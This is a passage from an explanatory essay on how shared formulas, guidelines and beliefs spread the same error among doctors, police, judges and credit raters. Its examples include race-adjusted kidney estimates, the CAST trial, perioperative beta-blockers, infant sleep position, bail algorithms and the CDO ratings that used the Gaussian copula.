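Prosecutors and the FBI objected strongly to the PCAST report. The FBI said that PCAST had made broad, unsupported assertions and had overlooked numerous published studies that met its criteria. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Justice Department would not adopt the recommendations on the use of forensic evidence in court. PCAST asked the department to name any such studies, and reported in a January 2017 addendum that the department had concluded it had no additional studies to submit.

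## Clinical guidelines and formulas that spread one error to every user

Doctors test their methods far more often than forensic examiners did, but they also follow written instructions shared by thousands of doctors. A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations from a medical society or government agency, for example on which patients should take a drug before an operation. A clinical formula turns a few measurements into a number, such as a patient's risk of a stroke. Either one can lead doctors who would otherwise have disagreed about a patient to the same answer. This reduces noise, but any mistake in the guideline or formula then affects every patient it covers.

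For a formula, the error correlation is close to 1 by design. Two doctors who enter the same blood result and age get the same number with the same error, as they would if they used the same AI model. If the error correlation (ρ) is 1, averaging their estimates leaves the mean squared error at B² + σ², no matter how many doctors take part. Their answers can differ only if they enter different data, such as a blood result from another day.

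### Estimating kidney function

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of blood the kidneys clean each minute, in millilitres, adjusted to a standard body size. It is hard to measure directly, so laboratories usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys fail. Muscular people also have more creatinine, so the estimating equation has to allow for the patient's build, which it does indirectly, using facts such as age and sex.

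The first widely used equation, MDRD, appeared in 1999 and also included race. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* quotes the justification for including it, that Black people have more muscle than white people on average, and calls this a misconception. The simplified MDRD multiplied the estimate by 1.212 for Black patients, and its 2009 successor, CKD-EPI, by 1.159.

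In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis start to gain waiting time for a donated kidney when their estimated GFR falls to 20. Suppose a woman's creatinine, age and sex give an estimate of 18. She qualifies if her records describe her as white. If they describe her as Black, the 2009 equation raises the estimate to 20.9 (18 × 1.159) and the older equation raises it to 21.8, so she does not qualify under either. A second hospital would probably have used one of the same two equations, so a second opinion would not have helped her. Under the 2009 equation, the multiplier kept any Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been between about 17.3 and 20 from qualifying.

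Kidney disease often progresses slowly, so a small difference in the estimate can mean a long delay. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, a study of Black patients with chronic kidney disease, found that the multiplier raised their estimates by 4.8 on average. Without it, their estimates would have fallen below 20 a median of 1.9 years sooner.

Researchers disagree about whether the multiplier made the estimates less accurate. The same study found that estimates with the multiplier were higher than measured GFR at the low levels that matter for transplants. But an earlier study of the same group of patients found that, over the whole range of kidney function, estimates were further from measured GFR without the multiplier than with it. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* argues that the 2009 equation matched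 measured GFR best. On this view, dropping the multiplier means diagnosing and treating Black patients while their kidneys still work better than those of other patients with the same diagnosis.

*Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimates that removing the multiplier from the 2009 equation would classify about 981,000 more Black American adults as having kidney disease. Laboratories had been missing those cases if the multiplier was wrong. Otherwise, removing it would give many healthy people a diagnosis.

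In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation, which ConsultantLive's *OPTN policy gave back time to waitlisted Black kidney candidates* describes as using only creatinine, age and sex. If Black patients and others with the same creatinine, age and sex have different kidney function on average, the new equation's estimates must be too high or too low on average for at least one group, and every doctor who uses it will share that error too.

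The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant waiting list, barred race-based formulas from 27 July 2022, according to SRTR (2024), the national transplant registry. But *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that the change did not help Black patients already on the list. From January 2023, OPTN therefore required transplant programmes to find the Black candidates whose kidney function estimate had been above 20 but would have been 20 or less without the multiplier, and to backdate their waiting time.

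By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a median of 1.7 years of extra waiting time credit, according to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026). When the wait time modification policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, while the rate among other candidates did not change significantly. This difference suggests that the policy caused the rise, although transplant rates then declined slowly in both groups.

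The multiplier almost certainly delayed more than 21,119 people. A programme has to document a patient's old estimate to prove that the patient qualifies, so anyone whose records are missing gets no time back. The count also leaves out people who died before 2023, and people whose doctors never referred them for a transplant because their estimates looked too good.

### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

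A shared line of reasoning can spread an error much as a formula does. Many patients have extra, premature heartbeats after a heart attack, and these patients are more likely to die than others. Several drugs could suppress the extra beats, so the drugs seemed likely to save lives. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) noted in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that doctors often used such drugs for this purpose.

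The evidence showed that the extra beats were a warning sign and that the drugs suppressed them, but not that suppressing them prevented deaths. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's official record, describes a pilot study of 500 patients that ended in July 1986 and was too small to detect an effect on deaths. The full trial, CAST, began enrolling patients in June 1987. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. Every patient in the main comparison had therefore already responded to the drug in a way a doctor would have counted as a success.

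In 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. According to NEJM Clinician's *Final report CAST study* (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 per cent) had died after an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent).

Individual doctors had little chance of noticing the harm. A doctor who gave these drugs to 20 such patients would have lost one or two of them within 10 months, instead of perhaps one, and could easily have blamed the heart attacks. The patients' heart tracings improved, so a colleague asked for a second opinion would probably also have concluded that the drugs were helping.

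The warning came in 1989, about three years after the pilot study ended, although doctors may have relied on the same reasoning for much longer. It might have come even later if the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had not followed the pilot with a trial large enough to measure the effect on deaths.

### Beta-blockers before surgery

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Surgery strains the heart, so doctors had reason to hope that a short course of these drugs would prevent heart attacks during and after an operation. *The effect of bisoprolol on perioperative mortality and myocardial infarction* (Poldermans, Boersma and colleagues, 1999) appeared to confirm this in high-risk patients having major surgery on their blood vessels. Two patients on the beta-blocker bisoprolol (3.4 per cent) died of heart problems or had a heart attack, compared with 18 (34 per cent)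 of those who received standard care. These percentages imply fewer than 60 patients in each group.

This trial, the first of a series called DECREASE, quickly influenced American policy. A 2001 report for the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government body, ranked beta-blockers second among practices that prevent deaths after surgery, according to *A nationwide observational cohort study of the relationship between beta-blockade and survival*. *Quantity Over Quality* reports that other organisations then made beta-blocker use a measure of the quality of care. Doctors therefore had a reason to prescribe the drugs even if the evidence did not persuade them.

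In 2008 a much larger trial, POISE, contradicted the policy. *Effects of extended-release metoprolol succinate in patients undergoing non-cardiac surgery (POISE trial)* (2008) covers 8,351 patients at 190 hospitals in 23 countries who were assigned either the beta-blocker metoprolol or a placebo. The drug prevented some heart attacks. But 3.1 per cent of patients on metoprolol died, compared with 2.3 per cent on placebo, about one extra death for every 125 patients. Strokes were also twice as common on metoprolol, at 1.0 per cent against 0.5 per cent.

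A year later, the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) nevertheless recommended starting beta-blockers before high-risk surgery in patients with narrowed heart arteries. *Perioperative β blockade* (Cole and Francis, 2014) notes that this was the society's strongest class of recommendation, which requires "evidence and/or general agreement" that a treatment works. The society could therefore accept agreement in place of evidence, as American judges did when they admitted a forensic technique because its practitioners accepted it. *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths* (Hawkes, 2013) reports that Poldermans had also chaired the committee that wrote the guideline. The society later said that the guideline reflected a group's discussion and not one person's position, but members who all trust the same trials can share the same error.

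In 2011 an investigation found scientific misconduct in the DECREASE trials. The investigators concluded that the data in one trial were fictitious, and they could not find proper records for others. They did not examine the original 1999 trial because it was too old for their remit. In 2013 Francis and colleagues combined the nine remaining trials of starting beta-blockers before surgery, which had 10,529 patients in total. Patients on the drugs were 27 per cent more likely to die, though the true figure could plausibly be from 1 to 60 per cent. The US agency revised its advice in 2013. The ESC kept its recommendation at the strongest level until 31 July 2014, more than six years after POISE and almost three after the investigation found misconduct.

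The number of deaths caused by the recommendation is uncertain. Francis's group estimated up to 10,000 a year in the United Kingdom. They started from the 47,286 deaths each year within 30 days of the operations the guideline covered. If a drug raises the death rate by 27 per cent, it causes 0.27/1.27, or 21 per cent, of the deaths among patients who take it, and 21 per cent of 47,286 is about 10,000. This assumes that every patient started the drug because of the guideline. If only a fifth did, the same method gives about 2,400. Even if they all did, the uncertainty in the 27 per cent gives a range of about 470 to 17,700 deaths. Francis said in an interview with NEJM (2013) that nobody could reliably assess the extent of the damage.

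In January 2014 Cole and Francis published a larger estimate of about 800,000 deaths across Europe over five years. They multiplied 40 million operations a year by a death rate of 1.9 per cent and by the same 21 per cent, according to Retraction Watch's *Quickest withdrawal ever?* (2014). The *European Heart Journal* removed the article within 48 hours because an editor had published it without peer review. One reader objected that many of the operations must have been minor, or on low-risk patients, whom the trials did not cover. If a fifth were major and half of those patients were at high risk, the estimate would fall to about 80,000.

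The European Society of Cardiology answered in *Beta Blockers and Perioperative Care* (2014) that POISE had used very high doses immediately before surgery, while its own guideline recommended starting with a low dose several days earlier. Francis's group disputed that the dose was high. Another review, *Perioperative beta blockade in noncardiac surgery* (2014), found that without the DECREASE studies there were too few data on starting the drugs two or more days before surgery. The society may have been right that POISE did not test its advice, but in that case no reliable trial had tested it.

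The question remains open for some patients. *Beta-Blocker Use in Patients Undergoing Non-Cardiac Surgery*, a more recent meta-analysis, found no significant effect on deaths overall but a possible benefit for people with heart failure.

### Advice to lay infants face down

From 1956 to 1985, editions of a bestselling childcare book by the American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended that infants sleep face down, and the advice became widespread. According to *Gender-Affirming Treatment of Gender Dysphoria in Youth*, which uses the episode to show the dangers of weak evidence, doctors believed that infants on their backs might choke on vomit, and that those on their fronts cried less and were less likely to develop flattened heads. These beliefs came mainly from clinical experience, and early research seemed to support them.

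At least one of these guidelines, to lay infants on their backs, was correct. Flattened heads became more common in Finland as parents began to do this, according to *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland*. But infants who slept on their fronts were more likely to die suddenly and without explanation, which doctors call sudden infant death syndrome. *Sudden infant death syndrome prevention* reports studies in Europe and the United States that compared infants who had died with infants who had not. The odds of sudden death were 2.3 to 13.1 times as high for those who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs.

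Again, individual doctors had little chance of noticing the harm. Between 1969 and 1980, Finland averaged 0.41 sudden infant deaths per 1,000 births. At that rate, a doctor responsible for 100 newborns a year would see one such death about every 24 years. Even if front sleeping had made the deaths several times as common, a doctor would have seen too few to connect them with a sleeping position, especially one that most colleagues recommended.

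This reversal came from observational studies, since researchers could hardly assign infants to a sleeping position they suspected could be fatal. Gilbert and colleagues concluded in a 2005 historical review that the evidence available by 1970 pointed to the danger. The American Academy of Pediatrics issued its first guidelines against front sleeping in 1992, 22 years after 1970 and 36 years after Spock's advice first appeared. *Implementation of Safe Sleep Practice Recommendations for Infants in Inpatient Wards* reports that sudden infant deaths then declined significantly.

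### How often established practices fail a test

A medical reversal occurs when a study finds that an established practice is no better than an earlier or simpler alternative. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010 for reversals. Of the 1,344 articles that examined a medical practice, 363 tested one already in use. According to HospiMedica's *Reversal of established medical practice common*, 146 of these (40 per cent) reversed the practice, 138 (38 per cent) reaffirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive.

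Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013) summarised the study as showing that about 40 per cent of current medical practices may be ineffective. That doesn't follow, because the 363 practices were not a random sample. Researchers have more reason to test a practice that some people already doubt, and the editors of a leading journal may prefer surprising results. But practices that nobody doubts may go untested for decades, and some of those may also be wrong.

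A larger study found a lower rate. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) examined 3,017 randomised trials, of which 1,644 tested established practices, and found 396 reversals, or 24 per cent of those tests. Only 209 of the reversals had a systematic review, which combines the results of several studies, that confirmed them. Counting only those lowers the rate to 13 per cent. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* also found a rate of 13 per cent, with 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices in leading cancer journals.

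Some of the trials do not show that the practice was useless. Herrera-Perez and colleagues list mammograms for women in their forties as a reversal because of a trial in which breast-cancer deaths were 17 per cent lower among women invited to screening. That difference was not statistically significant, but the result was compatible with a reduction of up to 34 per cent. They also counted a practice as established if a guideline recommended it or at least some doctors used it outside research. A reversal is therefore not always an error that most of the profession shared.

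The samples show that doctors have adopted many practices that later failed a test. They cannot show what proportion of all medical practice is wrong, how many doctors followed each practice or how much harm it did. Many reversed practices were probably harmless but wasteful, unlike the heart drugs in CAST.

### What uniformity gains and costs

A guideline or formula can spread its errors to every user and still be more accurate than doctors who decide for themselves. Suppose doctors who estimate a patient's kidney function unaided are unbiased, and their errors are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 10. A formula's errors also average zero, with a standard deviation of 6, but every doctor who uses it shares them. The mean squared error is 100 for one unaided doctor and 36 for the formula, so a patient who sees one doctor is much better off with the formula. The average of three unaided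 doctors is slightly more accurate than the formula, with a mean squared error of 33. But if the unaided doctors' errors correlate at 0.4, the mean squared error of their average cannot fall below 40, so the formula is more accurate however many doctors the patient consults.

Whether a formula increases the error that patients face therefore depends on how accurate it is, how many opinions they would otherwise get and how much those opinions overlap. Most patients see one doctor about most problems, which favours the formula. Uniformity does the most harm when a patient seeks a second opinion because something seems wrong, and the second doctor repeats the first one's calculation.

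Uniformity also makes it harder to discover that a recommendation is wrong. Researchers can compare patients at hospitals that give a drug before surgery with patients at hospitals that do not, allowing for other differences between them, but they lose that comparison once every hospital gives the drug. A trial solves the problem only if doctors are uncertain enough to let some patients go without the drug, and a quality measure that rewards giving it discourages them from doing so.

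Uniformity also lets one revision correct everybody. An error in a published equation is easier to find than one in a habit of thought, because anyone can read the multiplier and dispute it. The transplant network's 2022 rule required every US programme to change its formula for new candidates at once. But the old multipliers had been in use for more than twenty years, and earlier patients needed a separate correction that depended on old records. With beta-blockers, the ESC had the results of POISE before it published its 2009 guideline, so the committee's judgment caused the delay, not a lack of evidence. A single revision helps only if someone looks for errors and the people in charge of the guideline accept the findings.

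Doctors do not always follow guidelines, and this lowers the correlation between their errors. Finland formally revised its advice on infant sleep in 2000, but clinics there often kept recommending side sleeping for several years. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* notes that transplant centres varied in how consistently they corrected waiting times. Suppose a guideline is wrong for a patient, each doctor has a 70 per cent chance of following it, and those who don't follow it make the right choice. If the doctors decide independently, a second doctor will catch 30 per cent of the first one's errors. But departures from guidelines also deprive patients of good advice when the guideline is right, and in Finland they slowed a correction.

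A doctor can also ignore a recommendation more easily than a formula. The laboratory calculates the kidney estimate and prints it on the report, so a doctor who wants a different answer has to know which equation produced it and redo the calculation. The correlation between doctors' errors is therefore probably closest to 1 for formulas and lower for guidelines that leave doctors a choice.

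## Beliefs and rules of thumb shared by police and judges

Detectives judge whether a suspect is lying, and judges predict whether a defendant will return for trial, using beliefs about how people behave rather than a laboratory equation. They pick up these beliefs from manuals, courses and colleagues. The beliefs leave more room for individual judgment than a formula does, but they can still lead many people to the same wrong answer.

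### The signs of lying

Many American police officers learn a method of questioning named after John Reid, a former Chicago policeman. Its manual, *Criminal Interrogation and Confessions*, claims that liars look away, put a hand over their mouth when speaking and shift their posture unnaturally. An officer who sees such signs in an interview may move on to an interrogation, which aims to get a confession. The company that teaches the method has claimed that trained investigators can tell truth from deception with 85 per cent accuracy.

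Psychologists who combined studies of 158 possible signs of deception found that most had no connection with lying and the rest were generally weak indicators.

*I'm Innocent!* (Kassin and Fong, 1999) tested training in the Reid cues. Sixteen people either committed a mock crime, such as shoplifting or breaking into a computer, or did something similar but innocent, and then denied any crime under interrogation. Forty observers judged who was lying. Those trained in the cues were right about 46 per cent of the time and the others about 56 per cent, yet the trained observers were more confident and gave more reasons. The experiment was small, and some other training programmes have slightly improved accuracy, but it suggests that learning these cues can raise confidence without improving judgment.

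*He's guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002) distinguished between how well people tell liars from truth-tellers and how readily they call anyone a liar, which a simple accuracy score mixes together. Training and police experience made no difference to people's ability to detect lies, but they made people readier to see deception. Many suspects in a police station are guilty, so suspicion may often be correct there, but it does not help an officer recognise the innocent ones.

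People without this training tend to err the other way. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 24,483 people who judged whether others were lying. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies, because they were inclined to believe what they heard. Professionals whose work involves judging credibility did no better on average.

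Most of these experiments used lies with little at stake, and police may do better with real suspects. When Mann, Vrij and Bull (2004) showed 99 British officers clips from real interviews, the officers were right about 65 per cent of the time. But officers tended to be less accurate if they mentioned popular cues such as looking away and fidgeting, and more accurate if they paid attention to the suspect's story.

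### Why a second investigator adds little

Untrained people also judge deception from much the same behaviour. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, found that observers tend to judge people who seem incompetent or unsure of themselves as deceptive. These impressions are only weakly correlated with lying. Observers fail mainly because liars and truth-tellers behave so similarly, and a second observer has no better evidence to go on.

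Observers barely differ in their ability to detect lies. Bower, in *Lie defectives*, reports an analysis in which Bond and DePaulo found that almost nobody detected lies better than chance would predict. The people being judged differed much more, since some seem honest and others seem dishonest whether or not they are telling the truth.

Nearly every investigator will therefore have trouble correctly judging an innocent person with a shifty manner. Suppose half of innocent suspects have such a manner, and each investigator has a 70 per cent chance of judging them deceptive and a 10 per cent chance of judging the others deceptive. On average, each investigator misjudges 40 of every 100 innocent suspects, and two working separately both misjudge the same 25. The second investigator therefore corrects 15 of the first one's 40 errors. If their errors were independent, both would misjudge only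 16, and the second would correct 24.

Even independent opinions would be weak evidence at this level of accuracy. By Bond and DePaulo's figures, people judge 47 per cent of liars to be deceptive, but also 39 per cent of truth-tellers. If half of all suspects are lying, one judgement of deception raises the probability that a suspect is lying from 50 to 55 per cent. Five independent judgements of deception would raise it to 72 per cent, but if all five observers were reacting to the same nervousness, it would stay near 55.

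Kassin (2006) describes a military trial, *U.S. v. Bickel*, in which the defendant had confessed to rape after five agents interrogated him. No independent evidence pointed to him. When asked why they had questioned him so forcefully, one agent said the defendant's body language and reactions showed that he was not telling the whole truth. If all five had learned to read nervousness as guilt, their agreement would have added almost nothing to the judgment of one agent.

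Police investigators may expect to recognize a false confession. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) tested this by recording prison inmates who gave either a true account of their own crime or a false confession to somebody else's. Students judged the confessions more accurately than police investigators, who were more confident and more likely to believe a confession. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that half the confessions were false. The investigators' bias disappeared, but they became no more accurate and no less confident. Warning a profession about a shared bias can evidently correct it without improving its members' ability to tell cases apart.

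### Judges and misleading numbers

In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) gave short written problems to 167 US federal magistrate judges, who handle preliminary matters and some trials in the federal courts. The problems tested for five known reasoning errors. Despite the judges' experience weighing evidence, all five errors affected their answers, although two did so less than in studies of lay people.

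One problem tested anchoring, as did the study of breathless emergency patients. The judges read about a man severely injured in a road accident and decided how much to award him. Half of them first ruled on a request to dismiss the case on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The request plainly had no merit, but these judges awarded about $882,000 on average, compared with about $1,249,000 among the others. A panel of judges who had all read the request would probably have made a low award too, and adding members would not have raised it.

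Another problem had a correct answer, unlike the question of the award. A barrel had rolled out of a warehouse and injured a passer-by. Workers secured barrels carelessly once in 1,000 times. A carelessly secured barrel broke loose 90 per cent of the time, and a properly secured one 1 per cent of the time. Of every 100,000 barrels, 100 are carelessly secured, and 90 of those break loose. The other 99,900 are properly secured, and 999 of those break loose. The probability that carelessness caused the accident is therefore 90 out of 1,089, or about 8 per cent.

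About 41 per cent of the judges chose the correct range, 0 to 25 per cent. Almost as many chose 76 to 100 per cent, probably because they confused the chance that a carelessly handled barrel breaks loose with the chance that a barrel that broke loose was carelessly handled. Because most judges were wrong, three chosen at random and voting without discussion would have had a wrong majority about 63 per cent of the time.

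The same team has repeated some of these tests with other judges. In a 2006 study, specialist bankruptcy judges were also susceptible to anchoring and to framing, in which describing the same choice as a gain or a loss affects the decision. But several other irrelevant details, including the debtor's race and whether the debtor had apologised, did not measurably affect their decisions. In 2005 the team reported that judges often failed to disregard information they were legally required to ignore, though they succeeded in some situations, such as when deciding whether police had good reason for a search.

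Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie returned to anchoring in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (2015). They doubt that offering judges an opposing number helps, since people tend to settle on one of the numbers they are given. They see more promise in sentencing guidelines, which limit how far an irrelevant number can shift a sentence. Like a clinical formula, a guideline replaces influences that vary from judge to judge with one they all share, so its figures need to be right.

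All these experiments used written cases. Like the study of emergency patients, they report averages, so they cannot show whether a misleading number affects every judge a little or a few judges a lot.

### Bail decisions in New York

Bail decisions involve a prediction that researchers can sometimes check. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used records of more than half a million defendants to train an algorithm that estimated this risk from their current charge, criminal record and age.

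Checking the judges' predictions was difficult because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court. Judges also see things that the records omit, such as a family waiting in the courtroom. If they release the most reliable of the defendants who look risky on paper, any estimate of the detained defendants' risk based on the outcomes of those released will be too low.

Kleinberg and colleagues' solution relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 80 of every 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court. Strict judges release only 70, of whom nine miss court, so their ten extra detentions prevent three missed appearances. The algorithm can pick the ten defendants it rates riskiest from the 80 whom the lenient judges released. The researchers know which of the 80 missed court,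 so they can count how many missed appearances detaining those ten would have prevented. If the count is five, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judges, and the researchers haven't had to guess what jailed defendants would have done if released.

The algorithm was better than judges at choosing which defendants to detain. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), an article by Sunstein on the Blog of the APA, reports that by using it, the strictest judges could have detained the same number of people and achieved a 75.8 per cent larger reduction in "crime", the study's shorthand for missed court appearances. Judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court.

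In *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019), Sunstein argues that judges release so many high-risk defendants largely because of what he calls current offense bias. Judges give the current charge too much weight, so they treat high-risk defendants as low-risk when the charge is minor and low-risk defendants as high-risk when it is serious. The bias was not confined to the strictest judges, and it resembles the error of doctors who overrate the risk for thin patients and underrate it for heavy ones.

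Some judges released many more defendants than others, and the extra people whom strict judges detained came from across the range of risk instead of from its top. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict judges' decisions, and found that following its predictions gave better results than the decisions themselves. Such a model keeps the habits that judges share but drops much of their inconsistency, so its success suggests that inconsistency caused part of their error. The algorithm trained on actual outcomes did better still, so shared mistakes probably caused another part.

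### Different values and different predictions

A judge who detains more people than a colleague has not necessarily made a mistake. Suppose two judges correctly put a defendant's chance of missing court at 20 per cent. One releases him because he would lose his job if jailed, and the other detains him because she thinks a missed trial is worse. They disagree about values, and nothing he does later can prove either wrong. A third judge who puts the chance at 60 per cent and detains him has made a prediction error.

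Comparing judges with an algorithm at the same detention rate accounts for differences in strictness, but judges may also care about things that the algorithm was not designed to predict. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, worked out when decisions can reveal a mistake even when judges have such concerns. As UChicago Crime Lab (2024) explains in applying the method to the New York data, it first assumes that a judge predicts accurately, follows her own preferences and may have private information, and then tests whether her decisions fit those assumptions.

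Suppose a judge releases some defendants with long records of missed hearings, and half of them miss court again. Suppose also that other judges' cases show that at most a fifth of the defendants she detains with short records would have missed court. If past absences matter to her only as a sign of future ones, no degree of strictness can explain both choices, so she must be misjudging the risk.

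Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Rambachan's estimate that "at least 20%" of New York's judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The figure is a minimum because the test detects only judges whose decisions no preferences it allows could explain. Many of the other judges may make the same mistakes less clearly. The estimate therefore shows that some judges err systematically, but not that the whole profession shares their errors.

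Racial discrimination in bail decisions can mix judges' values with their predictions. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, attribute about two-thirds of the difference between white and Black release rates in New York to discrimination, meaning that judges treated defendants with the same risk differently. Some of it came from racial bias, which could reflect either a judge's preferences or an inaccurate stereotype. The rest was statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race as a guide to risk. An inaccurate stereotype is a prediction error, which better information could correct. A preference is not a prediction error, though it may be unjust or unlawful, and statistical discrimination can be accurate on average and still be wrong. An earlier version of the paper reports that the extent of discrimination varied considerably among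 judges.

### What an appeal adds

A panel of three or more judges usually hears an appeal. In *Appellate Panels and Second Opinions*, the legal scholar Saul Levmore argues that most appeals need only one reviewing judge at first. If that judge agreed with the lower court, the decision would stand. If not, a second reviewing judge would break the tie. He reasons that the trial judge's opinion is also evidence, which a panel ignores when it decides afresh.

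Suppose every judge, including the trial judge, has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent. A panel of three that decides afresh will be right 78.4 per cent of the time. Levmore's procedure is equally accurate, because a third vote cannot change the majority once two judges agree. It uses an average of only 1.42 appellate judges, because a second is needed only when the trial judge and the first reviewer disagree, which happens in 42 per cent of cases.

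Judges who attended similar law schools and read the same precedents may also misunderstand the same cases. Suppose they all get the same 20 of every 100 cases wrong, and each has an independent 87.5 per cent chance of being right in the other 80. Each judge is still right 70 per cent of the time, but both procedures are right only about 77 per cent of the time. A court of nine would be right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if the judges' errors were independent.

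Shared errors don't undermine Levmore's case for using fewer reviewers, because a full panel would repeat them anyway. But they make agreement between judges less trustworthy. When the trial judge and the first reviewer agree, they are wrong in 26 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent if their errors were independent. A reviewer with different knowledge, such as an accountant in a fraud case, might help more than another lawyer.

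Appeals also leave many factual errors uncorrected. American appellate courts generally accept a trial court's findings of fact unless those findings are clearly wrong, so they rarely reconsider whether a witness was lying. The judge who saw the witness is supposed to be better placed to decide, but research on lie detection gives little reason to think that watching someone's manner helps.

Levmore's reasoning depends on a case having a right answer. When judges disagree about how severe a punishment should be, as the 208 federal judges did in the sentencing study, a larger panel makes the result depend less on which judges hear the case. This is fairer to defendants with similar cases, but if the judges differ only in their values, the panel has no error to correct.

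## Common models, incentives and imitation in finance and economic forecasting

Rating agencies, banks and forecasting firms compete with one another and usually learn within a few years whether a borrower repaid or an economy grew, but they have made the same large mistakes together. They did so because they used the same model, relied on the same data, or had something to gain by staying close to their colleagues' views, and these causes often overlap.

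### One model for mortgage debt

A bank can pool thousands of home loans and sell investors rights to the borrowers' payments, divided into layers called tranches. When borrowers stop paying, the lowest tranche absorbs the losses first, and the top one loses money only after losses have used up all the others. Credit rating agencies, which grade debts by how likely the borrower is to repay, therefore gave the top tranches their best grade, AAA, and some of the lower ones BBB.

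BBB tranches were hard to sell. Banks found that they could buy them from many pools, combine them in a new pool and divide that into tranches as well. The result was a kind of collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, and the agencies rated most of it AAA. Its top tranche was safe only if few of the BBB tranches failed at the same time, so the rating depended on how closely their failures were correlated. (This correlation is between debts, not between experts' errors.)

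The rating agencies knew that defaults cluster. Among companies rated Ba, a grade for fairly risky debt, 6.1 per cent of those rated in 1974 defaulted within ten years, compared with 21.2 per cent of those rated in 1981. To allow for this, the agencies adopted a formula called the Gaussian copula. It gives each debt a hidden score, which depends partly on a factor common to all the debts and partly on chance, and the debt defaults if its score falls below a threshold. The higher the assumed correlation, the more the scores depend on the common factor.

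Suppose each debt in a large pool has a 5 per cent chance of default, and the top tranche loses money if more than half of them default. If the defaults were independent, this would practically never happen. Under the Gaussian copula model, the probability is 0.13 per cent at a correlation of 0.3, 1 per cent at 0.5 and 3.3 per cent at 0.8. A rater who assumes a correlation of 0.3 when the true value is 0.8 underestimates the risk by a factor of about 25.

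In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, MacKenzie (2011) used documents and 87 interviews to trace how the formula and its correlation spread. In 1997 J. P. Morgan published a detailed description of its version because it wanted other banks to trade a new kind of insurance against defaults. Standard & Poor's adopted a similar system in 2001, Fitch in 2003 and Moody's in 2004.

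S&P assumed a correlation of 0.3 between companies in the same industry, partly because this gave much the same ratings as its earlier, simpler rules. Few mortgage securities had ever defaulted, so S&P had little data to estimate a separate figure for them. According to one interviewee, it reused 0.3 partly for consistency. Moody's used its own past rating changes and also arrived at about 0.3. Fitch assumed 0.55 for securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit. But its model ran in yearly steps, so the higher figure may not have made its ratings stricter.

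Investors usually wanted ratings from at least two agencies. S&P and Moody's each rated between 85 and 95 per cent of all CDOs, while Fitch's share fell to about 15 per cent by 2006–7. The second rating therefore usually came from an agency that had made nearly the same assumption as the first.

At the time, a correlation of 0.3 looked cautious. One estimate from losses on US mortgage pools between 1995 and 2002 was only 0.06. But house prices had not fallen substantially nationwide since the Great Depression, so recent data could not show how mortgages would behave in such a fall.

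Around 2006, some specialists at one of the rating agencies applied the formula to the mortgages themselves, instead of starting from the ratings of the BBB tranches, and found a correlation of about 0.8. They knew their method was crude, and rating these CDOs was not their responsibility, so they never wrote up the result. Another interviewee told MacKenzie that assuming a correlation of even 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB tranches unprofitable to create.

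MacKenzie attributes much of the rating agencies' error to a division of labour. At each agency, one group rated the mortgage securities and gave them credit for spreading their loans over many regions, while another rated the CDOs and gave them credit for holding many securities. The agencies thus counted the same benefit twice, because the securities already held similar mixtures of loans, and combining them did little to reduce the remaining risk, which was a nationwide fall in house prices.

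MacKenzie compares the default rates that S&P's CDO system assumed in June 2006 with the fate, by July 2009, of US subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007:

| Original rating | Assumed to default within three years | Actually defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% |

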